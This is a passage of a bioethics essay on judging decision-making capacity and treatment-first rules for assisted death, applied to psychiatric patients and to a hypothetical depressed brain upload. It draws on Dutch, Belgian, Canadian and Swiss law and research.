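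Roff and Cook-Cottone found reports of at least 60 people with eating disorders who had an assisted death between 2012 and 2024. The reports that gave reasons emphasised that the patients had adequate capacity. If anorexia can change values without impairing understanding or reasoning, a finding of capacity might be accurate by the usual test and still miss the disease's effect on the patient's values. The review cannot show how often this happened, because most of the government reports contained too little detail even to verify the diagnosis.

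The main objection is that assessors who may judge a patient's values can overrule anyone who disagrees with them. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion also ranks something above her life, and doctors generally respect her refusal. Supporters of the values test will answer that they object to where the anorexic patient's ranking came from, whatever its content. They then need evidence of its origin, and the strangeness of the value is not such evidence. Kupsch and colleagues cite research suggesting that assessors' own values affect their findings on capacity, as do Roff and Cook-Cottone.

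One compromise is to compare the patient's choice with her own values instead of the assessor's. Kupsch and colleagues describe a bedside tool for checking whether a patient's reasons are consistent with her values, and a Swiss form that covers biography, emotions and outside pressure and includes a reminder for assessors to examine their own biases. The comparison works best when a patient became ill as an adult and can say what she cared about before. It works badly for someone who developed anorexia at thirteen and has no adult values from before the illness. The same difficulty affects many requests for assisted death because, as *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* points out, a very long illness makes it harder to tell whether the disorder has unduly influenced the wish to die.

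People also change their values for good reasons, or for no reason, without being ill. If a change began with the illness and the patient cannot connect it to anything else she cares about, the assessor should ask further questions. The change should count against her capacity only if her answers show that she cannot weigh the things she still says she values. This rule will allow some distorted choices, but a looser one would let assessors invalidate any unusual choice by a person with a diagnosis.

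### What doctors do in practice

Doernberg, Peteet and Kim (2016), in *Capacity Evaluations of Psychiatric Patients Requesting Assisted Death in the Netherlands*, examined how Dutch physicians had applied these ideas. They searched the published summaries of 66 psychiatric cases from 2011 to 2014 for any statement about the four abilities. Thirty-six summaries (55 per cent) contained only an overall judgment that the patient had capacity, including some for patients with psychotic disorders. Only five mentioned all four abilities. Physicians often stated whether depression or psychosis had affected capacity, but gave little explanation.

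The physicians disagreed about capacity in eight cases, and the review committees generally accepted the view of the physician who had carried out the request. In another case, the physicians found the patient capable even though they noted that some of the abilities were not intact. A summary can omit what a doctor did, so the study does not prove that the assessments were careless. Doernberg and colleagues acknowledge this but think the summaries probably reflect what the committees consider acceptable. Everyone in the sample died, so the study also cannot show how often Dutch doctors turn patients away because they lack capacity.

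Bosma and colleagues studied 72 later summaries, from 2017 to 2022, and found that the committees had faulted the physician in 11. The committees publish every case they fault but only a selection of the others, so the true rate is much lower than 11 in 72. In seven of the 11, the physician had not consulted an independent psychiatrist. In three, the physician had overruled a negative opinion without good enough arguments. One of those three cases concerned capacity. An independent psychiatrist had found the patient not competent to make the request, while a second consultant, who was not a psychiatrist, thought she met the conditions. The physician called this a "difference in interpretation" and went ahead. The committee judged that he had not been open enough to other doctors' views.

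That decision is stricter than the pattern Doernberg and colleagues described, though a single case cannot establish a trend. All 11 rulings depended on whom the physician had consulted and how he had dealt with their advice. A physician who consults the right people and records their agreement is therefore unlikely to be faulted, even if none of them carefully examined the patient's appreciation of her future.

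Better instruments might help, but no suitable one exists. Kupsch and colleagues found 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment. They analysed in detail five that covered all four abilities and could be applied to a patient's actual decision, but none of the five could be used for assisted suicide requests without limitations or changes. The main problem is appreciation, which the instruments usually measure by asking whether a patient acknowledges her illness and the treatment on offer. It is unclear how those questions apply to someone who is asking to die and has been offered no treatment.

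Without a standard instrument, the result can depend on who does the assessing. Roff and Cook-Cottone report low agreement between clinicians who judge capacity unaided, and modest evidence that clinicians tend to overestimate capacity. *Evaluation of Competence to Consent to Assisted Suicide* cites an Oregon survey in which only 6 per cent of psychiatrists were very confident about such assessments and 43 per cent were somewhat confident. A second, independent assessor is therefore worth having even when the first is experienced.

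### Refusing rescue

There is time for several interviews when a person requests assisted death, but not when a person refuses emergency treatment after a suicide attempt. American emergency departments almost always treat such patients anyway. The bioethicist Aleksy Tarasenko-Struc defends this practice as a default in *Do Suicide Attempters Have a Right Not to Be Stabilized in an Emergency?*, but argues that it is sometimes wrong.

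The argument for treating first rests on uncertainty. Many of these patients have a severe mental illness, and injury can confuse someone who was thinking clearly an hour before. The doctors often know nothing of the patient's history, and delaying treatment to find out may kill her. Many attempts are impulsive. In one survey that Tarasenko-Struc cites, 71 per cent of survivors had deliberated for an hour or less, and in another study about 78 per cent showed no overall regret at having survived. He cautions that these figures exclude everyone who died, but they make it likely that treatment saves many people whose wish to die would have passed.

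The opposing argument is that a competent patient may refuse any other life-saving treatment, so an exception for people who have tried to end their lives looks like discrimination. Tarasenko-Struc bases the right to refuse mainly on bodily integrity. Surgery and intubation enter a patient's body, and she keeps her claim against that even if she wants to die. He concludes that doctors should treat a patient who has attempted suicide unless four conditions hold. She must have capacity. Her wish to die must be strong, persistent and one she endorses on reflection. It must be a rational response to circumstances that she finds unbearable and that no reasonable intervention is likely to change. Finally, the doctors must have strong evidence of all this that they can obtain without endangering her. He also thinks doctors should respect a valid advance directive that refuses such treatment.

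Tarasenko-Struc's example of someone who meets the conditions is a prisoner with a long history of depression. Other inmates have repeatedly assaulted him, and he has tried many times to end his life. The emergency doctors and psychiatrists agree that he has capacity. The example is less clear than Tarasenko-Struc thinks, because the third condition counts non-medical interventions, and the prison could protect the man or move him. He may be competent, and his despair may be an accurate response to his situation, but the prison is responsible for that situation. If it won't protect him, it has little basis for claiming that it respects his autonomy by letting him die.

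The conditions are useful because they separate capacity from other reasons that might justify treating someone. A competent person can have a passing wish to die or a problem that can be remedied. On Tarasenko-Struc's view, either justifies treating her in an emergency, and a doctor can cite one of them without pretending that she is incompetent.

An upload could also refuse rescue. Suppose the server that Ines runs on begins to fail, and she refuses to let the operator move her to another. For a living patient, the uncertainty argument depends on the lack of time, but the operator can pause Ines while somebody checks her history and finds an assessor. A pause would not intrude on her body, and a short one need not harm her. Nobody can interview her while she is paused, however, so the operator must start her again somewhere safe for long enough to ask her. If he paused her without setting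 a date for that interview, he would override her refusal before anyone had judged whether she was fit to make it.

Ines is asking the operator to end her life, and even a binding right to refuse rescue would not entitle her to that. Tarasenko-Struc distinguishes a doctor who honours a refusal from one who intentionally ends a life, and says that he is discussing only the first.

### Applying the test to Ines

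An assessor would first make sure Ines knows that permanent deletion would destroy both of her saved states, including the healthy one, and that other treatments remain untried. If nobody has told her about the archive, her ignorance is the operator's fault and not a sign of incapacity. The assessor should also explain this information more than once. When the MacArthur researchers repeated their information one part at a time, the depressed patients' average score for understanding rose from 6.6 to 8.0 out of 10.

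Her appreciation will probably be the hardest part to assess. Suppose she says that a second treatment would not help her. This could be reasonable, because nobody has treated a depressed upload and evidence from biological patients might not apply. The assessor could ask her to imagine that the treatment had worked for nine in ten uploads as ill as she is. She is responding to evidence if she says this would change her estimate, though perhaps not her decision. But if she says it would fail for her however many others it had helped, because she is already ruined, that is the kind of belief the MacArthur interviewers scored as impaired.

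Ines might also say that she is a burden. *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* reports that some authors regard a sense of being a burden as a distortion that could affect capacity. In her case the belief is partly true, since the operator pays for the hardware. The assessor should find out what she concludes from this. If she has inferred from the expense that nobody could want her alive, somebody should ask the people who know her. He should also find out whether the operator has been mentioning the cost to her, because pressure would make her choice less voluntary even if she had full capacity.

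To test her reasoning, the assessor could ask why she wants permanent deletion rather than a long pause, and whether her reasons fit what else she says she wants. She might reply that she cannot bear the thought of anyone starting a copy of her in this condition. That reason supports destroying the later saved state, but not obviously the earlier, healthy one. If she sees this and has an answer, she is reasoning well. The last part of the test, expressing a choice, is usually easy, but it is worth asking her again in a few weeks. In the MacArthur study, 7.6 per cent of the depressed patients could not state a preference, and extreme ambivalence was the usual cause of such failures.

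Under the sliding standard, one conversation could be enough to show that Ines is competent today to ask for an afternoon's pause. Permanent deletion requires the strongest evidence, which a single interview four months into a severe depression could not provide. The operator should not be able to lower the standard by offering to delete the running instance and keep the archive, at least until someone has shown that this would be a smaller loss to Ines.

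An assessor who had to report after one interview should say that Ines has not yet been shown to have the capacity to decide on permanent deletion, rather than that she lacks it. A finding of incapacity might let other people decide for her, and she would then lose her say because the evidence was incomplete.

### What an assessor of an upload could add

The assessor of a living patient has an interview, some notes and perhaps a relative to ask. With Ines's permission, her assessor could also read two years of records from before she became depressed, and check whether she had expressed similar views about death when she was well. This would help with the problem of altered values, because he could use the records to date any change instead of relying on her memory, which depression might have distorted. He could also ask an earlier saved state of her, though how much authority that answer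 should have is a separate question.

Inspecting the running model could at first be no more reliable than an ordinary assessment by interview. The operator can record the activity of every simulated neuron, but no one knows what pattern of activity corresponds to appreciating one's future. To find out, researchers would need recordings from many uploads who had passed or failed such an assessment, and would have to rely on those results to label the recordings. Inspection might still catch gross faults, such as a region that had stopped responding.

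He could also start several copies of Ines and ask each one the question in different words. If they all gave the same answer for the same reasons, this would be better evidence of a stable wish than any psychiatrist now has. But each copy would be a severely depressed person started in order to be questioned about dying. The method would also help an operator who wanted to engineer her consent. An assessor should therefore rely on repeated interviews with the Ines who is already running.

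### Impairments peculiar to uploads

An upload could lose capacity in ways no psychiatrist has seen. A scan might miss a small region of the brain, or the software might get the strength of some connections wrong, and the upload might then speak fluently but be unable to imagine her own future. She might not notice, because she would have had the fault for as long as she had been an upload. Comparing her with her saved states would not reveal it either, because the operator made them all after the scan. The assessor would need evidence from her biological life, such as letters, recordings, old test results and accounts from people who knew her.

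A person left alone for decades, like one of the LoadBears, might also become confused or start to hallucinate, which would be an impairment. Or she might remain clear-headed and find her life intolerable. Her case would then resemble the prisoner's. She would have good reasons for wanting to die, and the operator could remove them by giving her company. If he reported her misery as incapacity, he would be blaming her mind for the effects of conditions he controls.

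An assessor could easily misjudge an uploaded or simulated person whose speed changes. If she ran at a hundred times ordinary speed, a week between two interviews would be nearly two years for her, and a change of mind that looked impulsive to him might follow months of thought. If she ran at a hundredth of ordinary speed, the week would be less than two hours for her, and a wish that seemed to have persisted might be a passing mood. Frequent pauses could leave her wrong about the date and outside events, which he might mistake for disorientation. He should interview her at his own speed if she can run at it, and measure in her time how long her wish has lasted.

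The four-part test is weakest when an operator has altered an upload's motives, because the upload may still pass it completely. If an operator who wanted to free some hardware reduced Ines's attachment to her own future, she could still describe permanent deletion accurately, understand that it would happen to her, reason consistently from what she now wants and state a firm choice. She would have all four abilities, but her choice might not be voluntary because of where her motives came from. Roff and Cook-Cottone list authentic desires among the conditions of a voluntary request, and for an upload, someone would have to verify that condition from the technical record. The assessor would need a log, kept by someone other than the operator, of every change to the model that did not result from its own running. If the log had gaps, a perfect interview should not be enough.

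All of these checks will turn up differences between Ines as she is and Ines as she was. A difference does not prove that she is unfit to decide, though an operator with a reason to refuse her, or an assessor with strong views, may treat it as proof. In the MacArthur study, depressed patients averaged 10.0 on a reasoning scale that ran from 0 to 14, and their healthy counterparts averaged 11.0. The difference was statistically reliable, yet fewer than one in twelve of the depressed patients fell into the impaired range, and some of the healthy volunteers did too. Grisso and Appelbaum had set that range by how rare such scores were among healthy people, and they warn that a score within it does not amount to a finding of incompetence.

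A comparison between two states of an upload would be much more sensitive, and so more misleading. Her model will differ from last month's if she is depressed, but also if she has read a book or quarrelled with a friend. Bereavement and religious conversion would probably produce large differences, and neither removes a person's right to decide. Laboratory findings about groups call for similar caution. *Decision-making competence in patients with depression and a history of suicide attempt* (Pavlou, Efstathiou and colleagues, 2024) describes impaired decision-making as one of the most consistent deficits reported in people with a history of suicidality. But a deficit common in a group may be absent in the person being assessed, or irrelevant to her choice.

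An assessor can use a difference to decide what to ask. If the model's response to imagined future events has weakened since Ines fell ill, he should question her closely about her future. If she can discuss it realistically and change her estimates when he gives her new evidence, the recording has not shown that she lacks capacity. If she cannot, her answers are the evidence against her capacity, and he could have obtained them without the recording.

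## Whether treatment should come before deletion

Suppose that after several interviews the assessor finds Ines competent to decide on permanent deletion. She has been ill for only months and has tried one treatment. A Dutch or Belgian doctor would almost certainly turn down a competent living patient in her position, because both countries also require irremediability, meaning that no reasonable treatment remains that would relieve the suffering. In practice this is a treatment-first rule, under which the patient must try reasonable treatment before anyone may grant her request. What she must try depends on who decides which treatments are reasonable.

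### The rules in four countries

*Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* explains that the Dutch act requires the physician to be satisfied that the suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improvement, and requires physician and patient to conclude together that no other reasonable solution exists. Nicolini, Jardas and colleagues (2023) compare this wording with the Belgian and Canadian laws in *Irremediability in psychiatric euthanasia*. Belgium also requires doctor and patient to agree that there is no reasonable alternative. Unless the patient is expected to die soon, at least a month must pass between her written request and her death. Dutch and Belgian guidelines tell doctors to judge a patient's prospects by current medical knowledge, so she cannot make her suffering irremediable just by refusing treatment.

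The joint conclusion was open to question in the case that established the Dutch practice. A psychiatrist named Chabot helped a 50-year-old woman to die after both her sons had died. She had refused medication and psychotherapy, and after two months of conversations he concluded that no treatment options were left. In 1994 the Supreme Court accepted that psychiatric suffering could justify an assisted death, but it found him guilty and imposed no penalty. None of the seven colleagues he said he had consulted had examined her. Since then, Dutch psychiatric patients seeking an assisted death have needed an independent expert's opinion. Such an expert might have asked whether this woman had run out of treatments or had only declined them.

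Canadian law gives the patient more say. Her suffering must be impossible to relieve under conditions she considers acceptable, so she can refuse a treatment her doctors recommend and still meet this requirement. She must also have an incurable condition and be in an advanced state of irreversible decline. According to the Canadian Psychiatric Association's *CPA statement on release of AMAD report on mental illness* (2026), assessors must already determine whether she has explored all reasonable treatment options.

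Nobody has yet been able to use the Canadian test for a mental illness alone. In 2021 Parliament opened assisted death to people who were not close to dying but excluded those whose only condition was a mental illness. The exclusion was due to expire in March 2023, but Parliament postponed the expiry to 2024 and then to 2027, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026). A parliamentary committee recommended in June 2026 that the exclusion continue indefinitely, and in October the government introduced Bill C-41 to remove the expiry date. In November members of Parliament voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to committee, according to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026). Unless both houses pass it before 17 March 2027, the exclusion will lapse.

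CityNews' *Liberals set to table bill restricting access to MAID* (2026) reported two reasons that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, gave for the bill: doctors disagree about whether some mental illnesses are irremediable, and people who cannot get psychiatric care might ask to die instead. The first is a reason to doubt that anyone can apply the test. The second is a complaint about the health service. An exclusion does not improve the service, but it does prevent deaths that better care would have prevented. In *Dissenting Report* (2026), Moodie, Wallin and Wells, three senators who sat on the committee, rejected its process as flawed and asked the government to refer the question to the Supreme Court.

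Bill C-41 would also prevent a mental illness from satisfying any part of the test when someone has a physical illness as well. Western Standard's *Fraser says MAiD 'never meant' for mental illness, law should reflect that* describes law professor Jocelyn Downie's argument that a person with Parkinson's disease whose intolerable suffering comes from severe bipolar disorder should qualify on the two conditions taken together. The line between physical and mental illness would be hard to draw for an upload. If a scanning fault in a few thousand simulated neurons made Ines despair, doctors might disagree about whether she had a brain injury or depression.

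Switzerland permits assisted suicide if the person who helps has no selfish motive. Tripi and colleagues note that doctors must also follow binding professional guidelines, and that the Federal Court has accepted assisted suicide for people with mental disorders under strict conditions. Because the court emphasised rigorous assessment of capacity and voluntariness, a finding of competence would probably count for more in Switzerland than in the other three countries. Some Canadians are already looking to Switzerland. CityNews' *Canadians with mental illness who saw MAID as an option feel abandoned* (2026) describes a retired paediatrician of 74, depressed since childhood, who was applying to a Swiss organisation because Canada would not consider her.

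### How often people recover

*Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* cites a study of Dutch case files from 2011 to 2014 in which 56 per cent of patients who received an assisted death for psychiatric suffering had refused some kind of treatment. The figure does not distinguish between a patient who declined a fifth drug after four had failed and one who declined the treatment most likely to help her, and it does not show how many would have recovered with the treatment they refused.

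Ethicists disagree about whether suffering can count as irremediable when the patient has refused treatment. Some hold that she must first try every possible treatment. Others would allow reasonable refusals, or count only the treatments she agrees to, partly because psychotherapy may not work on someone who has been forced into it. The strict position could require a patient to keep trying treatments indefinitely, since a psychiatrist can nearly always suggest another combination of drugs. Depressed patients could qualify too easily under the most permissive position, because their hopelessness may be what makes every treatment look unacceptable.

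Nicolini and colleagues reviewed the research on whether doctors can tell who will recover from treatment-resistant depression, the example that writers on both sides tend to use. Researchers do not agree on what the term means. One review found 155 definitions in 150 studies, and about half of the definitions required at least two failed treatments. Ines would not meet those after one failure, but she would meet the looser definition used in the best long-term studies, which required one failed antidepressant.

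The people in those long-term studies were much sicker than that definition suggests. Each of the four studies had 71 to 118 patients, who had been ill for an average of 16 to 22 years. In one, 60 per cent had reached full remission after about 39 months, while 40 per cent still had symptoms. A second study had almost the same split. This is more recovery than most people would expect after two decades of illness. But one research group carried out all four studies, two of them used the same patients, and at least some participants had received intensive hospital treatment, so people who ask to die may differ from the patients studied.

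Predicting a particular patient's outcome is harder. Nicolini and colleagues found 13 studies that tried to predict whether patients would respond to another treatment after earlier ones had failed, and 11 of these had fewer than fifty participants. They conclude that clinicians cannot accurately predict an individual's long-term chance of recovery, and therefore that nobody can meet the objective standard in Dutch and Belgian law.

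The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The statutes refer to a reasonable alternative, and a doctor can judge whether a treatment is reasonable from its burden and its approximate chance of success, as doctors do in the rest of medicine. If the law were instead read as requiring a doctor to know that a patient will never recover, no psychiatric patient could qualify. Under the reasonable-alternative standard, the figures support further treatment for most patients with severe depression, but they are less informative about someone who has already had every treatment those patients received.

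*Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* summarises interviews with Dutch psychiatrists who have experience of these requests. They said they mostly look back over the patient's history rather than make predictions, and ask whether she has done everything anyone could reasonably ask of her. By that standard, they cannot find her suffering irremediable if she refuses substantial treatment. Either most refusals in the earlier case files concerned minor treatments, or the psychiatrists described a stricter practice than the files record.

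Fifty-three Dutch and Belgian psychiatrists, all experienced assessors, agreed on demanding criteria for irremediability. The patient should have tried all the indicated biological and psychological treatments, and at least one aimed at living well despite the illness. Where necessary, there should also have been a serious effort to improve the patient's social situation. The complaints should have lasted at least a few years, if only to allow time for treatment. But the psychiatrists also agreed on the need to limit how many treatments a patient must undergo. Their agreement may not reflect the views of the wider field. In a survey of 248 Dutch psychiatrists, 44 per cent doubted that irremediability could be established or thought this impossible.

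Dutch requests for euthanasia on psychiatric grounds rarely succeed. A specialist euthanasia clinic analysed the files of 1,308 people who had made such requests, in a report that has not been peer reviewed. Twenty per cent withdrew their requests and the clinic rejected 68 per cent. Those who withdrew may have recovered, grown tired of the procedure, or felt better once somebody had taken them seriously. The report mentions eight people who died by suicide after a rejection, about one in a hundred of those rejected, but there may have been others the clinic never heard about.

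Canada's committee heard from one witness with a severe mental illness. Margaret McKinnon, a clinical psychologist who has had major depression for 40 years, testified in April 2026 that she would have applied for an assisted death a year earlier had it been available. She was mostly in sustained recovery when she testified. Her testimony is strong evidence that a persistent wish to die can pass even after decades. It does not show how often this happens, and to learn that, the committee should also have heard from people who had waited as long without improving. Kyle Thomson, who is 52 and has persistent depressive disorder, asked to testify and was told that the panels were "quite full".

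All this is good evidence for requiring treatment before deletion early in an illness. Ines has been ill for months, and the psychiatrists' criteria would require years. Nobody knows whether their figures hold for uploads, but they are the best starting point because a faithful model of her brain ought to share its capacity for recovery.

### Pausing instead of waiting

Opponents of psychiatric euthanasia rightly point out that a patient may have decades ahead of her in which researchers could find a treatment that works. The usual objection is that a living patient has to live through the wait, which is a great deal to ask of someone who finds each month unbearable. That objection would not apply to Ines, because the operator could pause her on Monday and start her again ten years later without her experiencing the time between.

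A pause also prevents the kind of recovery that living patients sometimes make without any new treatment, when their circumstances change or the illness runs its course. Ines would come out exactly as ill as she went in. Her prospects would improve only if other people had worked on a treatment in the meantime, and they would need to test it on depressed uploads who were running. She might also mind that, after ten years in storage, her friends would be ten years older and some of them might be dead.

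The greater danger is that the pause never ends. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone discovers an effective treatment. The chance of a discovery is then about 40 per cent within ten years and 79 per cent within thirty. If thirty years pass without one, the chance for the next year is still 5 per cent, and another year in storage still causes Ines no suffering. The operator's reason for waiting is therefore as strong as it was on the first day. He could be sincere and still never reach a date on which he ought to grant her request. Every illness would count as remediable, because a cure might always be found later.

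A pause is better for Ines than deletion only because she might wake up and recover. If nobody will ever start her again, the pause has no advantage for her. If somebody might, she has reason to care who it will be and what condition she will be in. The operator's successor or a thief could start a stored Ines while she was still depressed, and she asked for permanent deletion partly to rule this out. She therefore has grounds for complaint even if, as he might reply, an endless pause feels to her exactly like deletion.

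A better reply to the danger is to judge irremediability only by treatments that exist or that researchers can expect by a stated date. The operator could then offer to pause Ines for, say, five years while a named trial finishes, and to have her woken at the end, told the result and asked again. If the trial failed, he could offer one more pause. If she declined it, he could not refuse her request just because a treatment might be discovered someday. The limit on pauses would be somewhat arbitrary, as is the number of treatments a Dutch psychiatrist may ask for, but without one every request would lead to indefinite storage.

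A long pause needs Ines's consent in any case. The operator may stop her briefly while he finds an assessor. But if she is competent and would rather keep running than lose ten years with the people she knows, he has no more right to store her than a hospital has to sedate a patient until a drug arrives. None of this supports stricter rules for living patients, because they would have to suffer through the years that Ines could skip.

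### Two clocks

Canada's Bill C-41 proposes a pause similar to Belgium's one-month wait. The bill would let patients request an assisted death in advance, to be carried out after they lose the capacity to consent. According to Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access*, it would require a 30-day pause whenever assessors were uncertain whether the consent still held. A similar rule for uploads would have to specify whether the 30 days meant calendar time or time as the upload experiences it, since an upload could run faster or slower than a human brain.

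| Speed of the upload | How long 90 calendar days last for her | How long 90 of her days last for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of normal | About 22 hours | About 25 years |
| Normal | 90 days | 90 days |
| 100 times normal | About 25 years | About 22 hours |
| 1,000 times normal | About 246 years | About 2 hours and 10 minutes |

If a legislature required a waiting period of 90 calendar days, a suffering person running at 1,000 times normal speed would wait about 246 subjective years. If it required 90 subjective days, the wait would last about two hours, and an operator could start and finish it in one afternoon, before anyone outside had heard of the request.

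A waiting period tests whether Ines's wish lasts, which the law should measure in subjective time. It also gives outsiders time to examine her and to raise the alarm if the operator has been pressuring her, which takes calendar time. A sensible rule would therefore set a minimum for each kind of time. Ines might have to keep her wish for 90 days of her own time while at least 90 calendar days passed. If she ran at normal speed, the same 90 days would satisfy both minimums. If she usually ran fast, the operator could slow her down, or pause her for part of the calendar period with her agreement.

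Speed would distort treatment too. At 1,000 times normal speed, a twelve-month course of therapy would take less than nine hours. An operator who wanted to be thorough could put Ines through five such courses in two days and record this as a quick and conscientious effort, but she would have lived through five years of therapy. Any limit on how much treatment a patient must accept therefore has to be measured in the patient's subjective time. Ines would also need a therapist who could keep pace with her, which a human could not.

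### When treatment is worth trying

Suppose Ines would rate each month of a 12-month treatment at −1, where zero means having no experience. With probability p, the treatment would work and give her 120 months that she would rate at +1 each. If it failed, the operator would delete her at the end. The expected gain over deleting her now is 120p − 12, so by this measure the treatment is worth its burden if p is greater than 0.1.

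The treatment breaks even when p is 0.1. If it has a 40 per cent chance of working, the expected gain is 120 × 0.4 − 12, or 36 good months. If it has a 5 per cent chance, the result is −6, and she would do better on average to refuse it. The calculation also gives a treatment-first rule a stopping point. If a first treatment had a 40 per cent chance, a second 20 per cent and a third 5 per cent, the second would still be worth trying, with an expected gain of 12 months, but the third would not. The months she had already spent on failed treatments would matter to the decision only as evidence that the next one was less likely to work.

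These results depend heavily on the figures. If each month of treatment were rated −3, she would need a 30 per cent chance of recovery to break even. Depression often returns, and if the recovery instead lasted only 24 months, the break-even chance would rise to 50 per cent. But a pause could make treatment more worthwhile: if researchers needed five years to raise a treatment's chance of success from 5 to 40 per cent, she could skip those years and gain an expected 42 months of recovery.

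At a 40 per cent chance of success, the operator has a strong reason to offer the treatment and to make sure that Ines understands what she would be turning down, but this does not give him the authority to impose it. The ratings are his guesses about her experience, and she may know that her months are worse than −1. Even if his figures were perfect, she would be entitled to decline the gain. Doctors regularly let competent patients refuse operations that would probably do them good. If a positive expected gain were enough to override a refusal, surgeons could operate on these patients against their will. The expected gain is also only an average, and the 60 per cent for whom the treatment fails suffer for a year and get nothing.

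The authority to treat someone against her will must have another source, normally a finding that she cannot make the decision herself. A guardian could then reasonably use the same arithmetic, because there would be no competent refusal to weigh against it. Compulsory treatment sometimes works. In 1982 the Dutch psychiatrist van Ree described three patients who persistently wanted to die. Two ended their lives, and one recovered after a long involuntary treatment. But a good outcome for a patient who could not decide for herself does not justify forcing treatment on a competent person.

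But Ines wants help with deletion, and her right to refuse therapy does not oblige anyone to help her die. The operator could leave her free to refuse treatment but decline to delete her until she has tried it, as Dutch doctors in effect do. This condition is harder on Ines than on a Dutch patient, because she cannot go to another doctor or to Switzerland, and the operator also controls whether she keeps running. If he set no limit on the treatment, she would have to choose between continuing it indefinitely and remaining in misery, so her agreement to it would hardly be voluntary.

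A treatment-first rule for uploads is defensible if it avoids that. Someone other than the operator would have to name the treatments in advance, choosing only those whose chance of success clearly justified their burden. The rule would cap the total time in months of the upload's own life and let the upload spend any gaps between treatments paused. On this view, Ines could fairly be told after one failure to try another two or three treatments first, but not to go on until one worked.

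### Editing mood as treatment

An operator might be able to treat an upload's depression by editing the model directly, without drugs or conversation. This could mean adjusting the strength of some connections or changing how a class of simulated cells responds to its inputs. Antidepressants also change how the brain works, so alteration alone is no objection. Direct editing differs because it could be far more precise and because the person doing it could aim at a particular result.

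The aim of the treatment matters a great deal. Suppose one edit restored Ines's ability to enjoy music and to imagine next year, and left her memories and attachments as they were. She could then reconsider whether she wanted to live, and she might still say no. Suppose another edit removed only her wish to die. She would stop asking for deletion, but her illness would remain untreated and she might feel as wretched as before. An operator who measured success by whether his patients stopped complaining would find the second edit very attractive.

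An edit heals a person when it restores abilities she lost to illness and leaves her to use them as she likes. It begins to replace her when it changes what she cares about, or makes her content with things she had good reason to hate. Suppose Ines despaired because the operator had kept her isolated for a year. An edit that made her enjoy solitude would improve her mood, but it would make her a different sort of person so that the operator didn't have to find her company.

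The boundary between treating an illness and changing the person is often blurred. Successful treatment for depression usually changes a person's priorities, since she starts to care about work and friends again. If she cared about them before she fell ill, that is good evidence of recovery. Ines has a saved state from before her depression, and the operator could use it as a guide, moving only the parts of the model that regulate mood back towards their earlier values. She would keep the eight months of memories that a rollback would erase. But he would have to know which parts regulate mood, and an operator can run a brain without understanding it. He should tell her that the first edits would be experiments.

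The operator would need Ines's consent before the edit, as under LoadBear's contract. If she is competent, she can refuse it like any other treatment. If she is not, a guardian should prefer slower treatments that she could notice and object to as they happen. An edit should also be reversible, so the operator has to keep a record of her state beforehand, and somebody has to agree on when he would use it.

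The operator might propose testing the edit on a copy first. Trials on other people give only a rough idea of how a living patient will respond. A copy of Ines would respond almost exactly as she would, so a single trial could replace the uncertain 40 per cent estimate with a nearly definite answer. Repeating the edit on twenty identical copies would add little, because the results would mostly be the same.

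But the copy would be a severely depressed person who bore the whole risk. If the treatment took twelve bad months, she would live through all of them while the original waited in storage. The operator could learn just as much by saving the original's state and then treating her with her consent. Using a copy moves the same suffering to someone who had no say before she existed. Live Science reports that Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for painful or even lethal experiments if it assumes a backup will replace the copy that suffers. Present norms on self-experimentation forbid this, though he notes that views of acceptable risk have changed before.

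A trial on a copy might still be justified if it were short and nobody could predict whether the edit would cause serious harm. The operator should ask the copy as soon as she wakes and stop if she refuses. Since she would share Ines's memories up to that moment, she would probably agree if Ines had really been willing to take her place. He should also decide beforehand what to do if the edit works, because the copy would then be a recovered person with her own claim to go on living, and he could not treat her as a used test sample.

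### Uploads whom nobody can cure

Some uploads might be ill because of how they were made. Sandberg expected early scans to produce brain-damaged emulations. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* adds that a computer virus might make an emulation schizophrenic or anorexic. It quotes Sandberg's argument that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a human patient, it is wrong to do so to an emulation in the same condition. He says this duty of care could leave laboratories with many emulated patients who use significant resources without "any realistic chance of a 'cure'".

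The argument is conditional, and even for human patients the prohibition on pulling the plug is not absolute. Doctors may stop a ventilator when a competent patient refuses it, and often when it can no longer benefit her. But the computer running an upload should not be treated as a ventilator that its owner may withdraw, because a healthy upload needs it just as much as a damaged one does. If electricity counted as a medical treatment, an operator could stop any upload he liked.

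Many of these people might not want to die. Someone whose scan lost her memory for faces, or most of her vocabulary, could still enjoy her life, and it should not be ended because she contributes nothing to the technology. A damaged upload who was competent and wanted deletion would be in much the same position as Ines. If her doctors had no treatment for her, a treatment-first rule would give no reason to delay her deletion.

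The hardest cases are persons who suffer and cannot make decisions. They have not asked to be deleted, so consent cannot justify deleting them, but running them prolongs their suffering. A pause would stop the suffering at once and require little more than storage. It is clearly better for such a person than running in pain, and a guardian could choose it on her behalf. Because she could never refuse an extension, the guardian would have to set review dates and report at each one whether anyone was working on a repair.

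It is doubtful that many damaged uploads left in storage would ever be treated. A stored upload cannot complain and has no visitors, and the laboratory that made her would learn more by scanning someone new with a better machine. It might also be tempted to run her again for experiments because she was already damaged. Research on her condition could be justified only if it had a real prospect of helping her. A laboratory should set aside money for long-term care and repair before it starts its first emulation, because once there are damaged uploads, leaving them paused will be the cheapest option.

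## When earlier and present wishes conflict

A guardian who decides for an upload too ill to decide for herself would normally start with what she wanted while she was well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual legal order for living patients. The guardian follows an advance directive if the patient wrote one. Otherwise he tries to work out from her past decisions and values what she would have chosen. If that is impossible, he chooses what would generally be good for her.

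This order works well for someone who is permanently unconscious and has no present wishes, but less well for someone who is awake and now wants something else. In the best-known cases, a person with dementia once asked doctors not to prolong her life and now seems content. Ines's case is the reverse, since she presumably wanted to live eight months ago.

### The competent self and the present patient

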